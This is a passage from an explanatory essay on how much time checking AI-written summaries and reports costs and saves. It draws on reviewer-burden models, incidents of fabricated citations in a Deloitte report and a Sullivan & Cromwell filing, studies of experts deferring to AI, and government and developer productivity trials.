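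An aid that cut the full check from 110 minutes to less than about 37, with the same detection rate, would make it a better choice than the glance. The non-expert's best choice would then jump from five minutes of checking to about 37. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds similar jumps in a more general model, in which a small difference in people's ability to check can produce a large difference in how much they choose to check. In that model, AI makes strong checkers more valuable to an employer, while weak ones may rationally hand over too much and check too little.

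The non-expert could also compare answers from two AI models. Suppose this takes ten minutes and catches 36% of the errors, the share that disagreement revealed in the earlier example of two models with correlated errors. The net gain would be 64.4 minutes, more than with a glance but less than with an expert check.

### What better models change

Better models lower p. The table keeps the other numbers the same.

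| Chance of a material error | Expert check | Non-expert's glance | Non-expert's full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 61.4 | 0.8 | −39.4 |
| 20% | 78.2 | 55.4 | −17.2 |
| 10% | 86.6 | 82.7 | −6.1 |
| 5% | 90.8 | 96.4 | −0.6 |
| 1% | 94.2 | 107.3 | 3.9 |

When the error rate is below about 8%, the glance has a larger net gain than the 20-minute expert check. Non-experts benefit most from better models because they miss more of the errors. Readers may also catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, which would make checking even less worthwhile. But if the remaining errors are more serious, L rises and checking becomes more worthwhile.

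An expert could also respond to a better model by checking for less time. Lijo works out the best length for a check on the assumption that the chance of still having missed an error shrinks at a steady rate as checking continues. Checking is then worthwhile only when the chance of an error exceeds this threshold:

threshold = average time needed to find an error ÷ (L − F)

An expert who finds 80% of errors in 20 minutes needs 12.4 minutes on average to find one, so checking is worthwhile when more than 4.6% of summaries contain an error (12.4 ÷ 270). If 20% do, the best check lasts about 18 minutes, close to the 20 in the example. A non-expert who finds 70% of errors in 110 minutes needs 91 minutes on average, which raises the threshold to 34%, so the non-expert shouldn't check at all when the error rate is 20%.

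In Lijo's model, as long as p is above the threshold, an expert who always checks for the best length of time lets errors through at the same rate, however good the AI is. With a better AI, the expert spends less time checking, so the work gets faster but no more accurate. Accuracy improves only once the AI is good enough that nobody should check it, or when checking gets easier.

All this assumes that the user knows p, the error rate. Lijo tested what happens when a checker is given the wrong rate, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 to review AI-written financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted error. When told the true rate, Claude let no errors through. When told that the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. Based on the times given in its instructions, it saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135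 minutes to errors. This was one AI model following explicit instructions, so people might behave differently.

To be 95% confident that p is below 8%, someone would have to thoroughly check about 36 summaries of the same kind and find no material error in any of them. If the checker were a non-expert who misses 30% of errors, finding none would not justify that confidence.

### How long the task would take without AI

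The example assumes that everyone would need two hours without AI, but M is usually larger for a non-expert, who has to learn the background as well as read the sources. If an expert could do the task in one hour, the expert check would give a net saving of only 18.2 minutes. If a non-expert would need four hours, the glance would give a net saving of 175.4 minutes. The larger saving favours AI use by non-experts, although they are worse at catching its errors.

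A larger M does not make checking more worthwhile, because it adds the same amount to every row of the table. C may also rise with M, since whatever slows a non-expert's research will slow a full check too. If the full check took 220 minutes of the four hours, its net gain would be −7.2 minutes.

The formula also assumes that people make no mistakes without AI. A non-expert who researched the subject alone might have a 10% chance of making a material error and losing 300 minutes to it. Using the summary avoids that risk, which adds 30 minutes to the net gain of every check. For the same reason, Lijo counts only the additional errors that AI causes. M can also be zero, because someone who would never have read the sources saves no time by reading a summary of them, however much they learn from it.

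## The load on expert reviewers

When a non-expert writes a summary for somebody else, the writer saves time, but the recipient has to find the errors or accept them. In the earlier example, a non-expert who spends five minutes prompting and passes the summary on unread saves 115 minutes, while an expert spends about 25 minutes checking and repairing it. Together they still save time, so leaving the check to an expert can be sensible. But an expert can check and repair only about 19 such summaries in an eight-hour day. A colleague who did nothing but prompt a chatbot could produce 96 in that time, enough to occupy five experts.

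*AI Debt* (2026) compares unchecked AI work to a loan that somebody will have to repay by correcting it. The correction often falls to someone other than the person who used the AI, such as a judge, teacher, manager or client.

In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, Tate and Yang draw on a panel discussion with people from industry to describe how this works inside organisations. "Creators" who are good at prompting produce reports on subjects they do not know, then ask experts for a "sanity check". A creator can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and the reviewer then spends hours correcting and rewriting it. Creators used to do about 80% of the work on a draft and reviewers 20%, but Tate and Yang say these shares have now reversed.

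The reversal alone doesn't show that reviewers work more. Suppose a report used to take its creator 40 hours and its reviewer 10. If AI cuts the creator's time to two and a half hours, the reviewer's share of the total rises from 20% to 80%, even though the reviewer still spends 10 hours. Reviewers do work more if they receive more reports or have to make more corrections to each one, and Tate and Yang describe both. Some reviewers cope by leaving some problems uncorrected.

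### Responsibility without control

The engineer David Woods described the reviewer's position in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985). He imagined a computer consultant that recommends a solution for its user to accept or reject. The user gathers the data the machine requests, filters out its bad answers, and remains responsible for the outcome.

Woods doubted that users could really overrule the machine in practice, even if they had the authority to do so in principle. Some might reject everything, finding or inventing reasons to call the machine unreliable. Others might never overrule it, because the consequences of doing so wrongly were too serious. Woods called this a responsibility-authority double bind. It seldom arises with a human specialist, because someone who refers a problem to a specialist generally hands over the responsibility along with the authority.

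Repairing a machine's work can also be harder than it looks. Woods quotes an account of circuit designers whose software did most of a layout but left five wires unconnected. The engineer who had to finish it didn't know why the program had placed things where it did, and had to rethink the whole problem. An editor who finds one false claim in a summary may likewise have to recheck the sources to see what else depends on it.

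The most thorough way to check a machine's answers is to solve the problem independently and compare the results, but that uses up the time the machine was supposed to save. Woods preferred machines that give people evidence to make their own decisions. A later Google DeepMind experiment with quoted evidence and AI verdicts gave this preference some support.

Feigh applies the double bind to chatbots, and compares checking their work to supervising a very fast, polished intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice. Part of the burden is mental, because the reviewer doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it would take. People can generally tell when their own writing is good enough, but it is much less obvious when to stop checking. If a reviewer finds nothing after half an hour, the summary may be sound, or the reviewer may have missed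 an error. Lijo's rule for how long to check would help only if the reviewer knew how often such summaries contain errors, and someone who receives work from many colleagues rarely knows this.

Checking also takes an unpredictable amount of time, because each error starts another round of correcting and rechecking. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake they had found when fixing it took more work. Reviewing is also less motivating than writing, because a reviewer can spend an hour confirming that nothing was wrong and have no new pages to show for it. If the AI is usually right, the work feels unproductive and reviewers gradually become less vigilant.

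Feigh argues that employers who hold workers accountable for AI-assisted work must also give them the time, training and authority to check it. A reviewer with that authority could send a bad summary back to its author, which Woods's user could not do.

### How much poor work arrives

BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers in August and September 2025 about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but does little to advance the task. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% had received some in the past month, and each case took nearly two hours to deal with. More than half admitted sending it at least some of the time.

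These are self-reports, and recipients may have had to guess which poor work came from an AI. BetterUp also sells services that it presents as a remedy. It has published different figures for the size of the survey, including 1,004 respondents in a blog post.

AI also accounts for only part of the two hours. Jacobs, a journalist, quotes the BetterUp researcher Alex Liebscher as saying that each case took about 20 minutes longer than it would have if the sender had not used AI. BetterUp estimates the annual cost to a company of 10,000 people to be at least $9 million. If that figure counts the full two hours, as it appears to, counting only the extra 20 minutes would reduce it to about $1.5 million.

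Much of this work goes to people whose job isn't reviewing. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reports that 40% of it passed between peers, while 18% went from staff to their managers. Afterwards, 42% of recipients thought the senders less trustworthy, though this affects only senders whose colleagues notice.

Recipients may not know that a summary came from AI. In Lockey and Gillespie's survey of workers, 55% had passed off AI-generated material as their own and 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI. A reviewer who believes a careful colleague wrote a summary has less reason to doubt that its references exist.

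People who check their own AI output also report spending a lot of time on it. In a survey by Foxit, which sells document software, ordinary users said that AI saved them 3.6 hours a week and that they spent 3 hours and 50 minutes reviewing its output, according to Accounting Today. If they had already subtracted the reviewing time from their estimate, they still saved 3.6 hours a week. If not, they lost about 14 minutes.

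### Two failures of review

In July 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page report on automated penalties in the welfare system. It had agreed to pay Deloitte A$440,000 for the work. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found up to 20 errors in the report, including references to papers that did not exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

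The first error Rudge noticed was a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title suggested a subject outside her field, according to the Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). He decided at once that either an AI had invented it or it was "the world's best kept secret". Few people outside the field could have made that judgement. Anyone could have searched a library catalogue for the book, but most readers would have had no reason to pick out that reference.

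Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that it had used an AI system, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. It did not answer when the Associated Press asked whether AI had caused the errors. Deloitte said the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations (Fortune, 2025). If the findings stood without those sources, the sources had never supported them. Rudge said the report had used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy", citing it without anyone having read it. He considered the invented quotation more serious, because the report was in effect an audit of the department's compliance with the law.

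The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had stricter safeguards than most, but they also failed. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case that contained citations an AI had made up. Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, reports that the firm required its lawyers to check any AI output independently before sending it to a court, and to complete AI training that told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Andrew Dietderich, a partner, told the judge that the lawyers had not followed these rules. The firm's ordinary citation check had also missed the errors.

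That check had also missed human mistakes. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* quotes the firm's admission that some of the undetected errors seemed to come wholly or partly from manual error. So the failure can't be blamed entirely on how convincing AI text is.

The opposing lawyers, from Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026) reports that they told the court the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist. They presumably found these faults by looking up the sources. ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* reports that Sullivan & Cromwell's own corrections listed about three dozen errors, some of them clerical.

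Rudge and Boies Schiller caught errors that the responsible reviewers had missed. Rudge knew the people whose work the report cited, and Boies Schiller had a client who stood to gain if the motion was wrong. Neither document was a summary, but a summary that circulates within an office may have no reader with that knowledge or incentive.

Courts have begun to make people who file such errors pay for them. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a case in which an Oregon court ordered lawyers to pay their opponents just over $8,000 for the work of responding to a brief with AI errors and to the court's questions about it. Lawyers who overlook an opponent's errors may get nothing. A California court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated quotations but gave none of the money to the other side, because they had not noticed the fabrications either.

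Lawyers therefore have to check their opponents' sources as well as their own. One federal appeals court wrote that opposing counsel's failure to catch nonexistent cases "also gives us pause". The judges also had to trace false citations and ask for explanations, extra work they called "a case within a case".

Responsibility stays with the person who signs, as in Woods's double bind. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal prosecutor used AI to draft a brief and did not verify its contents. The court held him responsible for the authorities in it "regardless of how they came to appear in the brief". Bloomberg Government's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing* reports that the self-represented plaintiff had pointed out the fabricated quotations.

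### What expert reviewers overlook

Experts can check carefully and still overlook whole categories of error. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of research experience to judge AI answers about papers they had written. Each participant wrote 12 questions about three of their papers, read the AI's answers and said aloud what was wrong with them. They then went through the answers again with a list of questions about particular kinds of error.

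Without the list, all ten noticed places where the AI had misunderstood a paper, and eight noticed that it had missed a main point. Only one noticed false details in a citation, by chance, after seeing errors in their own name. With the list, eight noticed citation errors by the paper's count, although its text names only five of them. Rereading may also have helped, since nobody reread the answers without the list for comparison. The AI was Mixtral, a small older model, and a current one would probably invent fewer citations. But the study tested what experts look for, which may change more slowly than the models do.

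These scientists concentrated on the science, where their knowledge counted. A non-expert could have checked most of what they overlooked, because confirming an author's name or a page number takes no training in acoustics. Someone who can't judge a summary but has to pass it on could at least look up every reference before an expert assesses the substance. This would not help with omissions, which worried one of the scientists.

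Medical trials have tested how experts respond to wrong advice from an AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Whether they changed their answers depended heavily on the citations.

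| When the doctor and the AI disagreed | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

It was generally reasonable to trust an answer that seemed to have support. When most of the doctors who rated a question thought a source supported the AI's answer, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. But in the few cases where a wrong answer seemed to have support, most doctors who had been right gave up their correct answers. The researchers did not assign support at random, so doctors who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

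Experience helps reviewers catch bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced readers were about equally accurate, rating 80% and 82% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20% and 46%.

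Other trials found much less harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, while correct advice led them to fix a wrong one in 29. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

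*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports an even lower figure from a randomised trial, in which wrong AI results led pathologists into error in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the pathologists followed it into error about 10% of the times it was wrong. That is still far better than the radiologists did, and it suggests that experts with the evidence in front of them can resist most of an accurate system's mistakes.

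A person who receives a summary often has less evidence to check it against than a pathologist who has the slide. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, and that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often. An expert who gets a summary without its sources may have to check it from memory.

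### Twice as much code, with less human review

The best evidence that an organisation can absorb much more AI-written work comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer called in June 2025 for output to double. By April 2026 the average developer was proposing 44 code changes a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were also no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature.

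The company did this while reviewing some changes less closely than before. The number of proposed changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% of changes to 84%. These figures imply that the number of changes with a written human comment rose by roughly two-thirds, while the number without one quadrupled.

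Much of the earlier reviewing may have been unnecessary, or AI reviewers may have done it just as well. It is also possible that the harm has not appeared yet. Reverts capture only faults that somebody has found and chosen to undo, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. They found no sudden drop in quality but could not rule out harm.

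Other research also finds less human review where AI does more of the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and a somewhat smaller share of those that did. For developers who ran fleets of AI agents, the rate dropped below 30%, though it had already been unusually low in early 2024, at about half. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said AI reviewers helped with quality and speed, but those who used them did not find it any easier to keep up.

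The result from He and colleagues may not carry over to summaries, partly because the people who submitted the code were mostly professional programmers, who could judge a change before passing it on. A non-expert cannot do that with a summary. Code is also easier to test than prose. A developer can usually undo a bad change by restoring the previous version, but a manager may not be able to undo a decision based on a bad summary.

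Software companies also keep the records that made this study possible, but few organisations count how many summaries they later withdraw. If an office doubled its output of summaries and halved its checking, the number of known errors could stay the same because a smaller share of them would be caught.

### Where future reviewers will come from

Experts learned to review by doing junior work, and AI is now doing some of that work. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process can add to its human operators' problems instead of removing them. Woods asked how people who filter a machine's answers would acquire or keep the skill to do so, since people learn such skills through practice. Accounting Today reports the same argument from an MIT study about AI and entry-level jobs. Tate and Yang add that overloaded experts resign, and that their more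 junior replacements are readier to trust AI-written content and sign it off quickly.

The effect would appear slowly. Suppose a profession takes on 100 trainees a year, and each learns for ten years and then reviews for 30. In the long run it has 3,000 reviewers. If employers start hiring only 50 trainees a year, the number of reviewers stays the same for a decade and then falls gradually to 1,500. Once anyone notices a shortage, training replacements will take another ten years.

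AI could also train people faster. It can set as many exercises as a trainee wants and explain each mistake. A trainee could practise on summaries with planted errors and find out immediately which ones they had missed, whereas a junior in an ordinary job may wait months to learn of a mistake. In Wolfe and colleagues' visual search experiments, practice with immediate feedback helped people find rare targets.

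Faster training would make up for only part of a fall in hiring. In the example, if AI cut training from ten years to five, each person could review for 35 years instead of 30, and the profession would settle at 1,750 reviewers instead of 1,500, still far fewer than 3,000. This smaller number would be enough only if each reviewer could check much more or AI output needed much less checking.

How trainees use AI may matter more than how much they use it. Feigh cites an analysis of 86 studies in which people remembered what they had produced far better than what they had only read, so a junior who reads AI drafts all day may learn less than one who writes. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* similarly distinguishes trainees who use a model for guided learning from those who use it just to get answers. It reports that structured help from a model can improve diagnosis immediately,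 but that the model's convenience may lead trainees to trust it too much and think of fewer possibilities themselves. Better diagnosis with a model's help also doesn't show that a doctor could catch the model's mistakes.

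## What productivity studies count and leave out

The British Home Office, which decides asylum claims, gives its officials AI summaries of interviews in which applicants explain why they need protection. In March 2026 a minister told Parliament that the summaries cut the time officials spent reviewing an interview transcript by 23 minutes, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). The figure comes from a small 2024 pilot, reported in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

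### Summaries of asylum interviews

A transcript can run to 50 pages or more. In two eight-week rounds, officials who had summaries recorded their own times on 334 cases, and a smaller group without summaries did the same for 95. Those with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies about 72 minutes per transcript without a summary and 49 with one.

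The 23-minute saving leaves out most of the time spent checking. Specialists reviewed every summary before officials saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Officials handled those cases in the usual way, so the average saving across all summaries was about 21 minutes (0.91 × 23). The Home Office does not report how long the specialists took. If they averaged more than 21 minutes per summary, the pilot lost time overall. This is quite possible, because a thorough check for omissions means reading the transcript.

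The specialists' checks also limit what the pilot can show about errors. The Home Office sampled decisions from both groups and found similar quality, but the officials had seen only summaries that had passed the specialists' check. Since April 2026 all asylum caseworkers have had the tool, and specialists have checked few of its summaries. In *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, puts the share at 0.3% for April to July.

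The results of those checks are worse than the pilot's. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026), Illingworth reports that specialists checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. The published figures do not explain the other 19. Summaries that failed or raised concerns went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. The failure rate is therefore 22% of the 203 summaries by the first review, or 15% by the second.

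Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the standards differ. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries with missing information. Now a summary fails if specialists find it useless for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether it omits the most important facts, but a low score on that does not make it fail. The newer rates may therefore leave out many summaries with serious omissions. Claimants would be well placed to notice these omissions, but although they can correct the transcript, they never see the summary.

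A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* states that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. If they read the transcript as slowly as before, a summary that takes five minutes to read adds five minutes to their work instead of saving the 23 minutes. Illingworth concludes that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript.

Officials could still save some time without skipping evidence if they read the whole transcript once and later used the summary instead of rereading it. The Home Office designed the tool partly to help officials refamiliarise themselves with a case, and users described the summary as a refresher. But the Home Office reports only how many minutes officials spent, so readers cannot tell whether officials saved time this way or by skimming. Some officials said they saved little time because the summaries did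 not show where in the transcript each point came from.

The saving is not visible in the decision figures either. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that monthly decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. Staffing, policy and the mix of cases also affect these figures, so the changes don't show that the summaries slowed anyone down. A saving of 23 minutes would be hard to detect in a process with so many other delays.

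### Savings that people report

Other British departments have tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. In the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 300 staff kept diaries of their Copilot use. For each task, they recorded how long it took and estimated how long it would have taken without Copilot. For summarising research, the average difference was 1.6 hours.

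The department then made two corrections. It first counted the time spent as a loss if someone had not used Copilot's output, which reduced the saving to 1.4 hours. It then did the same for tasks people had done only because they had Copilot, which reduced the saving to 0.8 hours, half the original figure.

The second correction is probably too harsh. Someone who reads a summary of research they would otherwise have ignored spends extra time but may learn something useful, and the correction gives that no value. Still, it shows how easily a claim about time saved can include work that nobody would otherwise have done.

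The diaries recorded whether checking had taken more or less time than usual, but not how many minutes it took. In them, 22% of people said they had encountered false or misleading information from Copilot, but people could not report errors they had not noticed. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, though it had not collected much data on this.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 other staff. This is better than asking users to imagine working without Copilot, but the users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues. After adjusting for differences such as job, grade and interest in AI, the department estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. The estimate was 24 minutes for summarising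 information and 9 for summarising or transcribing meetings.

The headline figure is hard to interpret. The eight separate estimates average 19 minutes a day but add up to 155, while only 30% of users said that Copilot saved them more than an hour a day. The result also depends heavily on the adjustments. The estimate was 10 to 12 minutes before the department accounted for people's interest in AI.

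Interviews with 19 users showed that they trusted Copilot most when it drew on familiar material, because they could tell whether the result was right. They checked its output more closely when the subject was unfamiliar or the information came from the web. A few said checking took as much time as Copilot had saved, and one thought it would have been better to do the work by hand from the start. The average time saving therefore probably overstates what a non-expert who checks the output would save.

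A larger trial, the UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, gave licences to 20,000 staff. Users reported saving 26 minutes a day, but the Department for Work and Pensions points out that the trial had no formal comparison group.

### Timed tasks and graded work

Timing people avoids the problem of faulty estimates. The Department for Business and Trade watched 11 people do short tasks, six of them with Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports in 12 minutes 37 seconds on average, compared with 41 minutes 34 seconds for the others. The Copilot users' summaries scored 4 out of 5 for accuracy, and the others' scored 2.5. This is the most favourable result for summaries in any of these government trials. But the 11 people were spread over four kinds of task, so one or two unusually good or bad summaries could account for much of the difference.

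In the same sessions, Copilot users also finished their PowerPoint slides almost eight minutes sooner, but scored 1.5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for those without it. A study that only measured time would have counted both tasks as successes.

An Australian trial measured the quality of summaries instead of the time they took. In 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission had staff and the model Llama 2 summarise the same documents. Reviewers who did not know AI was involved gave the human summaries 81% and the AI ones 47%, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* reports that the AI summaries came closest to the human ones on coherence, scoring 10 out of 15 against the human summaries' 12. Llama 2 is long obsolete, so the scores don't show how well current models summarise.

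The best-known experiments on AI and office work did not test summaries of unfamiliar subjects. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks from their own lines of work, such as a press release or a delicate email. Half of them, chosen at random, had access to ChatGPT. Those people took 40% less time, and graders with experience in the same occupations scored their work 18% higher.

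The time measured in Noy and Zhang's experiment included any checking the writers chose to do, but not anything that might have happened afterwards, such as a client finding a mistake. The tasks needed few facts from outside the instructions, so a fluent text could earn a high grade without much research.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks about developing a new product, those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders scored about 40% higher. The researchers also set a business case designed to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants had to advise a company using a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the notes contained details that changed the answer they would get from the spreadsheet alone. About 84% of consultants without AI got it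 right, compared with between 60% and 70% of those with AI.

This second task was ordinary consulting work that lay outside the AI's abilities, though some accounts describe it as outside the consultants' field. The result therefore shows that AI can lead people into error on work they know how to do. It doesn't compare experts with non-experts. The consultants who used AI also wrote more persuasive recommendations, even when their answers were wrong, so a grader who looked only at the writing would have missed the harm.

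### Why novices can gain the most

Non-experts are least able to check AI output, yet several trials found that the least experienced or least skilled workers gained the most from AI. In Dell'Acqua and colleagues' study of consultants, scores on the tasks that suited GPT-4 rose by 43% for those who started below average and 17% for those who started above it.

The clearest case is *Generative AI at Work* (first released in 2023), in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant gradually. The assistant suggested replies during text chats, and agents could use, edit or ignore them. The researchers compared agents who had the tool with those who did not yet have it, and estimated that it raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 14%. The gain was 34% for novices and the least skilled agents,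 while the most experienced gained little.

The job suited people who could not judge every suggestion themselves. Agents handled the same kinds of problems repeatedly, and the developers had trained the tool to pick up what the company's best agents did, so novices were using the knowledge of colleagues who had solved the same problems before. Novices also had more to learn, so good suggestions could improve their work more.

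Feedback was also quick, because a customer whose software still didn't work could reply within minutes and the agent could try something else. The measure counted solved problems, so a fast reply that left the problem unsolved didn't count. But a fix that failed a week later might still have been counted as a solved problem.

In the writing and consulting experiments, qualified graders judged the work afterwards, so participants did not have to know whether it was good. If the AI wrote a good press release, its user got a good grade whether or not they could have recognised a bad one. The trials also ended once the work was graded, so a mistake that the graders missed harmed nobody.

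A person who asks for a summary of an unfamiliar topic often has none of these advantages. The topic may be uncommon, the person may never find out whether the summary was right, and no expert grades it. The novices in the trials were also new to the job but familiar with its subject. Becker, Rush and colleagues, whose trial is discussed next, write that studies usually find larger gains for less experienced workers, but they give no evidence that this extends to people working outside their field.

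### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

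Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. At these rates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, but the developers would believe it had taken about 80.

The trial counted more of the relevant work than most studies do. The measured time included checking the AI's code and making the changes that reviewers asked for. The projects had strict standards, so a developer could not easily finish sooner by submitting worse code. But the measured time did not include the reviewers' own time.

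The slowdown applies to developers who knew their projects unusually well and used models that are now obsolete. A non-expert who needs days to understand a subject has much more time to save. The finding about self-reports matters more here, because most claims about time saved by summaries depend on people's estimates. Even these experienced developers, who had just done the work, were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

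METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports that ten developers from the original study took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), while 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some people found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. Based partly on conversations with participants, METR thinks developers were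 probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

METR has since tried a different design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants were randomly assigned one of two models and had eight hours to make the same AI training script run faster. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This shows rapid progress between models, but not how much time either saves compared with using no AI. The results were also easy to check, because anyone can measure a script's running time.

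### More activity than output

Productivity studies can count activity or finished products, and the two can differ greatly. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. If both figures applied to the same programmers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before.

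Some of that extra activity may be useful, for instance if each release contains more improvements. But AI can also raise activity counts without giving users anything, by leading people to write longer code, divide work into smaller pieces or start projects they never finish.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed work at 718 companies from 2021 to early 2026. They compared changes at companies that had adopted AI tools with changes at those that had not yet. After companies adopted AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little help, lines of code rose by 30% and proposed changes by 23%. The number of finished pieces of work rose only slightly; the rise was not statistically significant, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

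Chen and Stratton trace part of the gap to reviewing. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. They also considered whether each finished piece of work had become larger, which would have hidden a real gain, but found no sign of this. Their measure of finished work reflects checking and repairs, because work held up in review does not count as finished, but it would still count a faulty product if nobody had noticed the fault.

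The number of proposed code changes, which doubled at the company He and colleagues studied, is also a measure of activity. The company may well have produced much more useful software, but the doubling alone does not establish that.

An office that counts summaries has the same problem, because staff who can produce one in seconds may produce many that nobody reads, as some of the diaries at the Department for Business and Trade suggest. The office would learn more by counting the decisions or reports that the summaries helped people finish, though it still would not know whether those decisions were right.

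### Whether checking limits productivity growth

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that the need to check AI's work limits how much it can raise productivity. As with the 109-minute reviews described earlier, a job can't take less time than the checking it requires. Productivity growth also slows as the job approaches that limit. If a report takes 90 minutes to write and 30 to check, halving the writing time saves 45 minutes, but the next two halvings save only about 23 and 11.

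The limit that checking places on productivity gains can rise, because checking can get faster too, and Feigh cautions that nobody has shown that the burden of checking is universal. If people skip the check, measured productivity rises, and the errors are found later or not at all.

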